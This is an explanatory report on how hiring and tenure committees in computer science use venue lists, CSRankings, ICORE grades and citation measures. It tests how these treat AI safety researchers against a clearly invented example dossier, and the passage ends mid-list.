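# Citation and venue-based evaluation of computer science faculty as applied to AI safety research

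## How computer science faculty are evaluated, and what counts as AI safety research

Computer science departments evaluate researchers mainly when hiring assistant professors and, some years later, when deciding whether to grant them tenure, a permanent post. Both times, reviewers read letters from other experts and some of the candidate's papers. They also look at less direct evidence, chiefly which conferences and journals accepted the candidate's papers and how often other researchers have cited them. Tools such as venue lists and the h-index turn that evidence into grades or numbers. A venue list selects or grades conferences and journals. An author's h-index is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each.

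Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, often complain that citation and venue-based measures undervalue their field's work. Testing this complaint requires knowing how a committee reaches its decision and at which steps a number can affect it.

### Why computer science publishes at conferences

In most sciences the respected place to publish is a journal, but in most of computer science it is a conference. Authors submit full papers, a programme committee of other researchers reviews them, and the organisers publish the accepted papers as proceedings. Such a conference is an archival venue, meaning that acceptance counts as final publication. After presenting a paper at a non-archival workshop, usually a short meeting alongside a conference, authors can still submit the same paper elsewhere.

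The standard defence of publishing in conferences rather than journals is *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman for the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. They wrote that conferences published a paper in about seven months, while journals took one to two years. Conference papers also received four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal, and researchers could present them to their peers in person. They conceded that page limits and the lack of time for polishing were real drawbacks. Their figures came from a 1994 book and described experimental work. Theorists had a longer habit of reworking conference papers for journals.

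In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, a CRA statement for deans and provosts, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) still describe peer-reviewed conferences as the primary venue, equal or preferred to journals, with acceptance rates typically below 20%. They also warn against comparing people across subfields, because doctoral students in some areas publish two or three papers in total while those in others publish several a year, and citation counts differ accordingly.

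Conferences no longer have as clear an advantage in speed. A longer companion document, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), notes that some subfields now put papers through journal-style review before the conference, which can lengthen the wait, and that many researchers post a preprint before any review. The preprint may then collect more citations than the reviewed version, so the same work has its venue attached to one document and most of its citations to another.

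### A hiring case

Candidates for a first faculty post tend to have longer records than they used to. Amato and colleagues cite CRA figures showing that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had completed a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018. In *The Academic Job Search*, Rohan Yadav (2026) describes going through the process as a Stanford doctoral student in programming languages and high-performance computing. Applications are due between late November and mid-December and contain a research statement of about three pages, a teaching statement, three to five letters of reference, and sometimes a diversity statement.

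Most applicants for faculty posts are rejected before the interview stage. The University of Michigan's computer science division interviewed 38 of its 591 applicants in 2023–24 and made 15 offers, according to reports reproduced in csguides' *Miscellaneous*, a page of advice for job seekers. The year before, it interviewed 44 of 442. The University of Southern California's *Faculty Search Committee Review* instructs committees for each subarea to read the files and bring recommendations to a faculty meeting, which chooses the first people to interview. A safety researcher's file would presumably go to the machine learning readers, or perhaps to security, and those readers would judge venues by their own subarea's standards.

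Nobody on a hiring committee reads hundreds of applications closely. Yadav, who sat on Stanford's committee the year before he applied, recalls showing some promising candidates to his adviser, Alex Aiken. Aiken scanned each file quickly and read only the letter from someone at a different institution who had not supervised the candidate. He reasoned that this writer had no prior reason to be kind, and that the letter would also show how widely the work was known.

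Publication counts are another shortcut, used in ways that range from written rubrics to personal rules of thumb. A hiring rubric at Michigan State University has reviewers consider papers per year, citation rates and the quality of the venues, as well as the depth and quality of the papers and preprints themselves. Rutgers' *Faculty Hiring Manual* leaves the procedure for reviewing applications to each committee. Welsh (2012), a former member of Harvard's hiring committee, advised applicants to have five or six papers at major conferences, ideally as first author, and said that workshop papers count for almost nothing. That is one person's advice from fourteen years ago, but a rule like this can affect decisions even if a committee never votes on it.

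The name of a candidate's doctoral university is another shortcut. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) uses the education and employment histories of computer science faculty and finds that only 12% took a post at a university more prestigious than the one where they trained. The figure is partly a result of the method, which ranks universities from the same hiring data by looking for orderings with as few upward moves as possible. Even so, a committee that ignored publication measures might rely on other crude signals, such as university prestige, instead of reading the papers.

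Candidates who pass the first cut have a short video interview, typically in January or February, and then visit the department for about two days. They give a long talk, meet faculty one at a time and answer questions about their plans. By this stage the faculty have much better evidence than a venue count, so the count probably matters most in the first cut.

### A tenure case

A tenure review takes longer and has more layers. The candidate assembles a dossier, and the department asks senior researchers at other institutions for written assessments, called external letters. Oregon State University's *EECS General Promotion and Tenure Manual* (2023) provides for six to eight letter writers, who receive three papers chosen by the candidate. The CRA now recommends four or five letters for promotion and about three for hiring because it is worried about the burden on the field.

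In 1999 the Computing Research Association wrote that a review has to connect the candidate's own intellectual contribution to the benefits claimed for it, and then judge how large those benefits are. It treated peers' letters as the main direct evidence for both, and the standing of the venue as indirect evidence. A letter writer can explain that a workshop paper changed how a subfield runs its experiments, but can also count papers at famous conferences, which makes the count part of an expert's assessment in the candidate's file.

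The department then votes. At the University of Oregon (2017), the department head does not vote but adds a separate statement explaining any peculiarities of the profession, such as the role of books versus articles or the meaning of author order. The file then goes to the dean or provost and, at many universities, to a committee with members from every faculty. A historian or chemist on that committee may never have heard of NeurIPS, one of the three largest machine learning conferences. UC Riverside therefore advises departments to evaluate publication outlets in their letters, possibly using measures such as journal rankings and impact factors, and to compare these with the standards of the discipline. According to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department sends the college committee the CRA's statement on conference papers. An external grade for a conference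 is more convenient for readers outside the field than for the department's own machine learning faculty.

Venue grades can also enter faculty evaluation from outside the university, through national funding. Brazil's federal agency for graduate education, for example, has used a system of venue grades called Qualis to rate graduate programmes, which gives departments a reason to care about the grades regardless of what their members think of them.

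### Formal rules and informal habits

When a number appears in a written rule, a candidate can plan for it and appeal to it. The clearest example is the University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020). It defines a refereed paper as "significant" if its venue is among the top 20 in a Google Scholar engineering and computer science subcategory or has an h-index of at least 20 there. Any paper, including a workshop paper, also qualifies if it has at least 30 citations from people other than its authors. For tenure, a "meritorious" research record needs ten refereed publications, two of them significant, and each significant one beyond two counts double. An "excellent" record needs fifteen, with three significant. The candidate also needs external funding and positive letters. The department describes these thresholds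 as sufficient but not necessary, and strong outside recognition can make up for a minor shortfall.

Most written criteria are looser. American University's *Computer Science TPR Guidelines* (2023) list acceptance rates, impact factors and prestige ratings as common indicators of a journal's quality, and accept conference papers as evidence of progress. Boston University's *CS Department Faculty Expectations* (2022) give weight to publication in top-tier conferences, but require reviewers to also consider citations and expert opinion of the work's long-term significance. A committee could rely on numbers almost as much or as little as it liked and still follow that wording.

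Some universities publish lists of venues without saying how tenure reviewers should use them. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* (2026), revised in April, names journals and conferences by subfield and puts an asterisk beside those that count in CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their papers at selected conferences. The list omits several venues that matter to safety researchers, including the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) and the language-model conference COLM. Because it has no instructions for tenure reviewers, an omission need not hurt a candidate, though colleagues may still check papers against it. Departments also have a stake in such rankings. Northeastern University, for example, tells prospective faculty that its computing college is in the CSRankings top 20.

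Amato and colleagues link the use of counts in faculty evaluation to the volume of publication, which leaves some peers unable to evaluate a whole body of work critically. They add that counting may in turn encourage incremental papers, plagiarism and collusion among reviewers.

### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from AI systems that are misaligned, misused or unreliable. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Misuse is when a person uses a working system for a harmful end. An unreliable system fails at its task, for instance when its inputs differ from its training data. Some insiders use a narrower definition. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the field as developing techniques for AI systems to learn what people want, which is roughly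 alignment alone. Even under the wider definition, one cataloguer may count a paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) as safety research and another as ordinary security research, so any count of safety papers depends on such choices.

Three archival conferences publish a good deal of work at or near those edges:

- SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, covers attacks on learning systems, privacy and reliability.
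- FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, covers the social effects of automated systems and ways of holding their makers to account.
- AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, brings technical work together with philosophy, law and policy.

Much safety research bypasses conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who post preprints or write on LessWrong, a discussion forum, because peer review is too slow for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complains in the article that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, that they bypass conferences because the people they want to reach already work with them, they do not know how to write machine learning papers,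 or they are too busy. Most of these researchers do not apply for faculty jobs, however, and those who do have a strong incentive to learn how to write such papers.

The Forum post's author and one critic disagree about that incentive. The author wants more peer-reviewed papers because they force researchers to solve concrete problems. The critic replies that the need to publish steers academics towards current systems and quick subproblems, and away from the core difficulties. Neither offers data. If the critic is right, a publication count could look fair to safety researchers at universities because work on the least publishable topics would already have moved elsewhere.

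### The claim in three premises

The complaint that evaluation disadvantages safety researchers combines three separate premises:

1. Safety papers miss the venues that evaluators count.
2. Other researchers cite safety papers less, or more slowly, than comparable papers.
3. Hiring and tenure committees rely on venue counts and citation numbers.

The argument requires the premise about committees and at least one of the other two. The shortfall, whether in papers at listed conferences or in speed of citation, must also be in a measure the department uses. Having few papers at listed conferences, for example, does no harm in a department that looks only at citations. The written criteria above partly support the premise about committees. Many of them mention metrics, but nearly always alongside evaluation letters, which can outweigh the metrics.

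### The example dossier

The systems are easier to compare when applied to a single record. The invented record below is for a safety researcher with ten papers over five years, including three workshop papers with no archival version.

| Paper | Venue | Type | Authors | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NeurIPS | Conference | 4 | 120 |
| 2 | ICLR | Conference | 5 | 64 |
| 3 | ICML | Conference | 8 | 41 |
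| 4 | SaTML | Conference | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | SaTML | Conference | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | FAccT | Conference | 5 | 15 |
| 7 | TMLR | Journal | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | Workshop | Non-archival | 4 | 310 |
| 9 | Workshop | Non-archival | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | Workshop | Non-archival | 4 | 1 |

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the main general conferences in machine learning. The ten papers have 593 citations in total, and paper 8 has 310 of them, a little over half.

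Under the Colorado Springs rule, paper 8 can determine whether the record reaches the threshold of ten publications for a meritorious rating. If few of the citations are self-citations, papers 1, 2, 3 and 8 are significant on citations alone. Two of them count once and two count double, which makes six, and papers 4 to 7 bring the total to ten. Without paper 8 the total is eight. These are minimum figures, since papers 4 to 7 would also be significant if their venues passed the Google Scholar test, and the smaller workshop papers would count if they had received several written reviews. The department may also credit a highly cited paper with one extra publication for every further 30 citations, which would add nine for paper 8. Under Welsh's rule of thumb for hiring, paper 8 would have counted for almost nothing.

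## CSRankings: counting papers at selected conferences

CSRankings gives no credit for paper 8, the most cited in the example dossier, because it appeared at a workshop and the site counts only papers at a short list of conferences. Emery Berger, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed and maintains the site. He offers it as an alternative to the ranking in *US News and World Report*, which asks department heads and directors of graduate studies for their opinions of other departments. The main audience for CSRankings is people choosing where to do a doctorate. Some departments have borrowed its list of conferences, so the list can matter to a job candidate even though the site does not rank candidates.

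### From a paper to a department's score

The calculation starts with a list of faculty. Papoutsaki and colleagues built the original list, and volunteers have since corrected and extended it, according to CSRankings' contributor guide, *Computer Science Rankings*. Anyone can submit a change through a form, but the maintainers process changes quarterly, so a new professor may wait three months to appear.

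CSRankings' *Frequently asked questions* requires that a person hold a full-time, tenure-track post and be able to supervise a computer science doctoral student alone. Full-time means at least a 75% appointment for the whole academic year. The home department doesn't matter, so a statistician or electrical engineer who meets these conditions qualifies. Postdocs and research scientists do not qualify, so a university safety group staffed mostly by them would earn points only through the professors who co-author its papers.

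The site then looks up each person's papers in DBLP, a bibliography of computer science publications. It keeps papers of at least six pages from the chosen conferences and divides one point evenly among each paper's authors. These points add up to the adjusted count. A professor with three co-authors gets 0.25 points, and if the other three are students or company employees, nobody receives the remaining 0.75. If one of the students later becomes a professor, that student's 0.25 starts to count, so a department that hires a new assistant professor also gains credit for papers from that person's doctorate.

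In the example dossier, only papers 1 to 3 count:

1/4 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 0.575 points

The researcher would have 2.275 points if all ten papers had appeared at counted conferences, so the actual CSRankings score is about a quarter of the possible total. The three workshop papers account for 0.75 of the missing points. The other 0.95 comes from the two SaTML papers, the FAccT paper and the TMLR paper, all of which passed peer review at archival venues.

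To rank departments, the site adds up the adjusted counts of each department's faculty within each research area and combines the areas with a geometric mean. For N areas with adjusted counts a₁ to a_N, the department's score is

((a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (a_N + 1))^(1/N)

Users choose which areas to include. Because of the added 1, a department with no papers in some area does not score zero overall.

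A geometric mean rewards breadth. If a user selects only machine learning and security, a department with 8 points in machine learning and 2 in security scores √(9 × 3) = 5.20. One more point in machine learning raises that to √(10 × 3) = 5.48, while one more in security adds nearly three times as much, raising it to √(9 × 4) = 6.00. If the user selects all 27 of the site's areas, the gains shrink to about 0.4% and 1.1%, but the ratio between them hardly changes. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a school with 10 papers in each of two areas outranks one with 50 papers in the first and none in the second. If those are adjusted counts, the scores are 11 and about 7.1.

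Some safety research could suit either kind of conference. For example, a paper on extracting private training data from a language model could reasonably go to NeurIPS or USENIX Security. Publishing at the security conference would help the ranking of the department above far more. It would help less in a department with a large security group and little machine learning. The choice affects the department's score but not the researcher's own adjusted count.

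The example researcher gets no such benefit, because CSRankings does not count SaTML. If this person joined the department above, the three machine learning papers, which have 225 citations in total, would raise its score from 5.20 to 5.36. If the site also counted SaTML under security, the two papers there, which have 31 citations in total, would raise the score further, to 5.79. The second increase is more than twice the first.

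### Which conferences count

As of July 2026, Berger's site, *Computer Science Rankings*, lists four security conferences but sets one of them, NDSS, apart. Several other areas have a similar second group. Luo used the site's areas and conferences and counted 64 conferences in 27 areas, which matches the total for the site's main groups alone. The conferences in the second groups, including NDSS, therefore presumably do not count unless a user turns them on.

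These are the areas closest to AI safety research:

| Area | Main group | Set apart |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | AAAI, IJCAI | |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | KDD |
| Natural language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | |
| Web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | |
| Computer security | CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security | NDSS |

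KDD, a data mining conference, is the least certain entry. Washington State University marks KDD with an asterisk as a CSRankings venue, but Luo names only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as the top machine learning conferences.

SaTML, FAccT, AIES and COLM are not on the list. DBLP's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* covers FAccT's proceedings for every year from 2022 to 2025, so missing data cannot explain its absence. TMLR is not listed because it is a journal and the site counts conference papers.

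A new conference could join the list in two ways, both hard for a safety conference. The first is for the site to create a new area. Most existing areas correspond to special interest groups of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. Researchers from at least 50 R1 institutions (the American universities with the most research activity) must also have published in the area's top conferences over the past ten years. It would be hard to show that a field is a separate area if its papers are spread over machine learning, security and policy conferences.

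A conference can also join an existing area, but it must roughly match the conferences already there in number of submissions, selectivity and impact. Berger argues that a weaker conference would give researchers an easier way to earn the same point. An older copy of CSRankings' *Frequently asked questions* illustrates the standard with PLDI and POPL, the two main programming languages conferences. They received about 300 and 220 submissions a year and accepted 20% and 21% of them. Their h5-medians, a Google Scholar measure of how often a venue's most cited recent papers are cited, were 69 and 65.

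By those standards, a conference with 300 submissions can be at the top of its area. In machine learning, it would have to match NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which together published 9,364 papers in 2024 by Luo's count. A small specialist conference could be as selective as NeurIPS and still be too small to qualify. The rule makes sense for comparing general machine learning conferences, but it doesn't help much in judging the quality of a paper at SaTML.

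Researchers in other fields have asked for changes. One page of CSRankings' public issue tracker lists five open requests that users made between September 2022 and December 2023. One user proposed counting AISTATS, a well-regarded conference on machine learning and statistics, and another proposed counting workshop proceedings in computer vision. A third objected in December 2022 to the removal of KDD. None of the five requests concerned SaTML, FAccT, AIES or COLM, but they are a small sample from a tracker whose numbering had passed 6,600. CSRankings' standing answer to questions about a missing conference is that it is not roughly equivalent to those already counted in its area.

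### The case for counting papers

In the CSRankings FAQ, Berger concedes that counting papers is bean-counting and says the aim is to "count the right beans". His argument is mostly about the alternatives to this method.

Outsiders can check a count of papers line by line, but they can't check how respondents to a reputation survey arrived at ratings for dozens of departments they may know only slightly. The count is also hard to inflate, because researchers have to get each paper accepted at a selective conference, which most of them were already trying to do.

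Berger considers citations too easy to manipulate. Some universities have told their faculty to cite one another, and groups of researchers have formed "citation cartels" to do the same. Citation data are also incomplete, change quickly and sometimes mix up authors with similar names. Even so, the project's guide calls using citations in some form a long-term goal, and other department rankings, such as Temple University's *Scholar Ranking*, already use them.

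Berger adds that the chosen conferences already serve as a proxy for citations, since their papers are on average cited much more than papers at less selective venues. That may well be true, and the average is what matters for a department with hundreds of papers, but it is a poor guide to a single researcher with ten. Paper 8 has 310 citations, more than papers 1 to 7 combined (278), yet CSRankings gives it the same credit as paper 10, which has one.

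The site describes itself as a GOTO ranking, after four standards for ranking computer science departments: good data, open, transparent and objective. CSRankings does well on transparency, since anyone can read the formula, the code and the faculty list. It is somewhat less open, because the licence forbids people to distribute anything they build from the code or data. Its objectivity is the most debatable, because the arithmetic involves no opinion but the choice of conferences does. Berger chose them in consultation with faculty at a range of institutions and, in some fields, by surveying recent programme committees. The ranking therefore still relies on academics' opinions, but of conferences rather than departments, and they probably know more about conferences.

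### Objections to the formula

Critics in computer security, robotics and computational biology have raised several objections since the site's early days. The most familiar is that adding co-authors lowers a department's score. A professor who writes a paper with one student earns half a point, but only a third of a point if a second student joins, even if that student improves the paper and learns a good deal from the work. In fields that depend on collaboration, such as robotics, a department of people who work alone would look better than it should.

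Berger answers that giving every author full credit would be worse, because anyone could then raise a department's score by adding names. He also considered dividing the point only among authors who are in the faculty database. Under that rule, a professor would lose credit whenever a former student became a professor, and would do better to work with people in industry, who are not in the database, than with other academics. These are good reasons to prefer the present rule to the two alternatives, but each added co-author still reduces the credit the others receive, including when safety researchers work with company laboratories. The example researcher gets 0.125 points for the eight-author ICML paper, half as much as for the four-author NeurIPS paper.

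Another objection is that the geometric mean adjusts for differences in publication rates between areas, but nothing in the formula adjusts for differences within an area. Security includes mathematical work, often by two or three people, and experimental work by larger teams. A researcher who can do both gets more credit per paper for the mathematical work. Machine learning safety has a similar mix, from theory papers with few authors to large evaluations of language models, so two safety researchers with equally good records could have quite different adjusted counts.

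The most important objection for safety research is that CSRankings gives no credit for papers outside its list. Under the main list, for example, a paper at NDSS, a respected security conference, does not count. Researchers whose topics do not appeal to the programme committees of the chosen conferences cannot get partial credit by publishing elsewhere. In computational biology, where researchers publish mostly in journals, a department may do well because one person happened to publish at a listed conference, while the leading groups in the field get little credit. Papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* do not count either, because DBLP does not index those journals.

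How much this hurts safety researchers depends on where they publish. Someone who publishes mainly at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR is no worse off in CSRankings than any other machine learning researcher. The example record loses credit because only three of its ten papers appeared at those conferences. A later section covers how many safety papers they accept.

### How departments use the list

Most of the written evidence is about venue lists and publicity, and very little is about hiring decisions. Washington State University's asterisks are the clearest sign that a department considers CSRankings when it describes good places to publish. The same document lists many conferences without asterisks, including AISTATS and UAI in machine learning, so the department does not limit respectable work to the CSRankings selection.

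Florida State University's (2018) list of "top conferences" closely matches the one on CSRankings. The areas have nearly the same names, and the security entry consists of the same three conferences. The list contains no reference to CSRankings or statement of its purpose, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Fixed lists also become outdated. This one omits ICLR, so a reviewer who used it today would credit the example researcher with 0.375 points instead of 0.575.

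The University of Central Florida's *CS Rankings Incentive Program* goes further and rewards graduate students for publishing at the site's conferences. The department says it wants to be more visible and strengthen its brand, which it hopes will bring better doctoral applicants and more success with grants. This is direct evidence that a department changes its incentives because of CSRankings, but the incentives are for students rather than faculty. A student interested in AI safety would have a small extra reason to send a paper to NeurIPS instead of SaTML.

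Universities also use the ranking to promote themselves. A copy of the home page with data from November 2024 links to mentions of CSRankings by Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh, Michigan, Rutgers and the Technion, and by researchers such as Yann LeCun. A department that advertises its rank plausibly has some reason to favour candidates who would improve it, especially since new faculty members' earlier papers count towards the department's rank. However, none of these documents shows a hiring committee doing so.

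Other departments don't use CSRankings. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs uses its Google Scholar thresholds instead. American University has no list of venues and asks reviewers to interpret every indicator of quality in context.

The only other evidence is anecdotal. Computer scientists tell of colleagues who moved their families across the country to join a department that US News ranked slightly higher. Such stories suggest that academics take rankings seriously, but they are not about CSRankings and do not show how anyone was hired. A candidate can reasonably expect some reviewers to have the CSRankings conferences in mind, but the evidence does not show that departments in general hire by adjusted count.

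### Replacing the list with estimated values

Many of the objections are about the sharp line between listed and unlisted venues, and one remedy is to give every venue its own value. Keselman (2019) did this in *Venue Analytics* without asking anyone which venues were good. He used nearly three million papers from DBLP, written by about 1.8 million authors and published in 11,255 conferences and journals from 1970 to the start of 2019.

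Keselman set up a regression in which each row is an author, each column is a venue, and each cell holds the author's papers at that venue. The regression finds a value for each venue so that the sum over an author's papers best predicts some outcome. The main version predicts whether the author is a professor at one of the top 40 universities. Two other versions predict the size of National Science Foundation grants, using about 407,000 awards, and the salaries of 2,436 University of California professors. A venue gets a high value if people who publish there tend to have good posts, large grants or high pay. An author's score is the sum of the values of their papers, and a university's score is the sum of its faculty's scores.

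Keselman tested the university scores by comparing them with the 2018 US News ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The result was 0.780 for the venue scores, 0.724 for CSRankings and 0.585 for a simple count of papers. At the level of whole universities, distinguishing between venues improves agreement with the survey, and estimated venue values agree with it slightly better than a hand-picked list does.

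It is less clear that this makes them better. Berger wanted to replace the US News survey, so agreement with it is an odd test of success. The main version is also somewhat circular, because Keselman took the top 40 universities from CSRankings. If those universities have favoured certain conferences when hiring, the regression will assign high values to those conferences.

The results are less encouraging for individual researchers. Keselman compared several measures for 148 professors at Carnegie Mellon, the largest department on CSRankings, using rank correlations that also have a maximum of 1. The CSRankings count had a correlation of 0.56 with the h-index, and the venue scores had 0.75. The plain number of papers had a higher correlation than either, at 0.79, partly because people with more papers can have a higher h-index. The venue scores also had a correlation of 0.94 with the number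 of papers, so within this one strong department they ranked people much as a simple count would have.

The same data are relevant to the dispute over how to credit co-authors. Keselman compared giving each author a full point for every paper with splitting the point evenly. Scores based on full credit matched a count of influential citations slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.71 in the best version of the model. The even split may still discourage collaboration, but this evidence suggests that it does not greatly change who ranks highest.

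Estimated values would at least give some credit to papers outside the top conferences, but they might still be unfair to safety research. Keselman warns that the faculty version may undervalue areas whose graduates go into industry, and many safety researchers take jobs at AI companies. The grant version may undervalue areas that need little money. The method also has trouble with new venues, because it needs years of data on authors whose careers are known. Keselman's data end before SaTML existed, and such a young conference would have had few professors among its past authors anyway.

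### Adjusting for the effort behind a paper

CSRankings compares departments across areas, but a committee often has to compare people. A year's work yields more papers in some areas than in others, and Luo tried to measure the difference in ICLR points. One ICLR point is the average effort behind one paper at a top machine learning conference. Luo calculated the effort per paper in each area by dividing the total effort there by the number of papers at the area's top conferences, using paper counts from DBLP for 2019 to 2023.

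Nobody records research effort, so Luo used the number of faculty as a proxy, counting 30,402 people at 646 universities in the CSRankings database. Someone who publishes in two areas counts as half a person in each. The method assumes that the average effort per professor is the same in every area and that most of this effort goes into papers for the top conferences.

Machine learning is 1.00 by definition. Computer vision is 0.83, natural language processing 1.08, the general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) 1.89, computer security 3.15 and programming languages 5.03. Taken literally, these figures mean that a security paper takes as much effort as about three NeurIPS papers. Luo cautions that they do not measure how difficult or valuable the work is, since funding, the number of students and reviewers' expectations all affect them.

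The exact figures call for caution. Computational biology has the highest value, 5.34, but its researchers publish largely in journals, so the method counts the people, misses much of their work, and overstates the effort behind each conference paper. Companies publish heavily at machine learning conferences, and their papers are counted while their staff are not, which probably makes a machine learning paper appear to take less effort than it does. The method also splits people evenly between areas, so a professor with twenty machine learning papers and one security paper counts as half a security researcher, which exaggerates the effort behind security papers. The broad finding that machine learning faculty publish more top papers per person than security faculty is much more reliable than the ratio of 3.15.

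In the earlier example of a department with 8 points in machine learning and 2 in security, an extra security point was worth nearly three times an extra machine learning point. If a security paper also takes about three times the effort, as the estimate suggests, the larger reward roughly matches the extra work, and a safety researcher would gain little by changing conferences to help the department's rank.

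Luo then ranked universities by adding up ICLR points, again split among authors, with no geometric mean. For 1970 to 2024, the same ten universities lead both rankings, but lower down the formula matters a good deal. Princeton, which is especially strong in algorithms, rises from 29th on CSRankings to 17th on Luo's ranking. Northeastern University falls from 18th to 28th because its papers are spread evenly over many areas, which the geometric mean rewards.

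The part of the study most relevant to hiring covers 57 doctoral students and postdocs who gave job talks at a top-30 department in 2024–2025. Their first-author papers earned them an average of about 7.5 ICLR points. Candidates in systems averaged clearly more than candidates in AI, which Luo attributes to departments' recent efforts to hire in AI. The sample includes only people who had already been invited to speak, so it cannot show how many points a candidate needs. Luo also noticed that one candidate had several papers at COLT, a learning theory conference, which earned no points because CSRankings does not list it.

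A safety researcher with papers at SaTML is in the same position. If the example researcher is first author of all ten papers, the three at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are worth 3 ICLR points, well below the average of 7.5. If the two SaTML papers had appeared at CCS or USENIX Security instead, they would have added 6.3 points, for a total of 9.3.

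## ICORE: conference grades set by expert committees

ICORE, a list run by computer science societies in several countries, grades hundreds of conferences from A* down to C. CSRankings either counts a conference or ignores it, but under ICORE a paper outside the top few venues can still earn some credit. ICORE gives an A* to COLT, the learning theory conference that CSRankings leaves out. Committees of academics decide the grades, using both data and their own judgement.

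### From an Australian list to an international one

The Computing Research and Education Association of Australasia (CORE) started the list. According to GII-GRIN-SCIE, a partnership of Italian and Spanish computing societies, CORE has rated conferences since 2008, first on its own and then as part of ERA, Australia's national assessment of university research. ERA later dropped its ratings, but CORE kept updating the list.

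The Italian and Spanish societies (GII-GRIN-SCIE) had their own rating, which combined three existing ones, including CORE's. They have since joined CORE to run a single list, called International CORE (ICORE), under a committee with members from all the societies. The new partners kept CORE's procedures and planned to add an area for computer engineering, which GII-GRIN-SCIE considered under-represented.

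### How a conference gets its grade

About every three years, ICORE invites submissions. For the 2026 list, ICORE accepted them from 1 May to 12 June 2025. Any suitably qualified academic can propose a new conference or ask for a higher grade for an existing one, though collecting the data takes a couple of days' work. ICORE sets these conditions:

- The conference has met at least three times, and each of the last three meetings produced at least ten full research papers.
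- Reviewers read full papers, not just abstracts, before accepting them.
- The papers are mainly about computing.
- DBLP and Scopus, a commercial citation database, each hold at least five years of data on the conference.

A conference less than five years old may get the tag "NEW" instead of a grade, if the managers agree.

A committee for the relevant area then decides the grade. ICORE had ten area chairs in 2026, including separate chairs for artificial intelligence, machine learning, cybersecurity and the theory of computation. Each conference's page on the ICORE site links to the submitted data and a summary of the decision.

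These summaries suggest that who publishes at a conference can count for more with the committees than how often its papers are cited. CLUSTER, a cluster computing conference, got a B. CORE found that its citations matched the average for a B conference, but that its strongest authors had h-indices below that average, only a minority of experts in the area had published there recently, and few senior academics sat on its programme committee. ICBC, a blockchain conference, asked for an A. CORE described its citations as quite strong and its acceptance rate as competitive, but gave it a C, mainly because its authors were less established and its programme committee had many very junior members.

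In its note on the 2026 round, ICORE explains most of the grades:

- **A\*** means an A conference that is also a flagship of its field. It need not have more citations than an A conference.
- **A** means excellent.
- **B** means good to very good.
- **C** is the lowest grade, and a new conference must at least reach its standard to join the list.
- **National or Regional** means that the conference takes place in one country or a small group of countries, usually with a local chair. It is weaker than an A conference, but the tag does not show whether it is closer to B or C.

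A grade applies only to full papers in the main track, so a workshop paper at NeurIPS does not share the conference's A*.

### Grades for the example dossier

*Search Official Conference Rankings (2026)*, an independent copy of the list, gives these grades for the main venues of interest to safety researchers:

| Conference | 2026 grade | Papers in the example dossier |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A* | 1 |
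| ICLR | A* | 2 |
| ICML | A* | 3 |
| AIES | C | None |
| SaTML | Not listed | 4 and 5 |
| FAccT | Not listed | 6 |
| COLM | Not listed | None |

The example researcher has three A* papers, the same three that CSRankings counts, and seven papers without a grade. ICORE does not grade TMLR because it is a journal, and the three workshop papers, including the one with 310 citations, also have no grade. Unlike CSRankings, ICORE does not divide credit among authors, so the eight-author ICML paper counts as much as the four-author NeurIPS paper.

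ICORE gives more credit than CSRankings to researchers who publish just below the top conferences, if those conferences are on its list. In machine learning, AISTATS and UAI have an A. In security, ACSAC, ESORICS and the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy also have an A. If the two SaTML papers had appeared at any of those three security conferences, the researcher would also have two A papers. If the FAccT paper had appeared at AIES, it would have a C. That might not be an improvement on having no grade, because a reader who sees a C may assume the paper is weak, while a reader who sees no grade has to find out more about the conference or ask a colleague.

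SaTML and COLM are probably missing because they are too new. SaTML first met in 2023 and COLM in 2024, so neither had five years of data when submissions closed. If the next list appears around 2029, an author from the first SaTML will have waited six years for the conference to be graded, about as long as many assistant professors have before a tenure decision.

FAccT is older, so its absence is harder to explain. Perhaps nobody submitted it, or a committee rejected it, possibly because some of its papers belong more to law or social science than to computing. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because ICORE does not individually notify people whose proposed conferences it rejects. But ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, lists FAccT among the top-tier venues where its members regularly publish.

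ICORE's coverage of machine learning has other gaps too. The Conference on Robot Learning, for example, is on the list but has no grade.

### The downgrades in formal methods

Some safety researchers try to prove mathematically that an AI system has a certain property, for example that no small change to an image can make a classifier change its answer. They draw on formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications. Three conferences in or near this field fell from A to B in the 2026 round:

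- FM, the symposium run by the association Formal Methods Europe
- FoSSaCS, which covers the theoretical foundations of software
- ITP, which covers software that helps people write proofs and checks them

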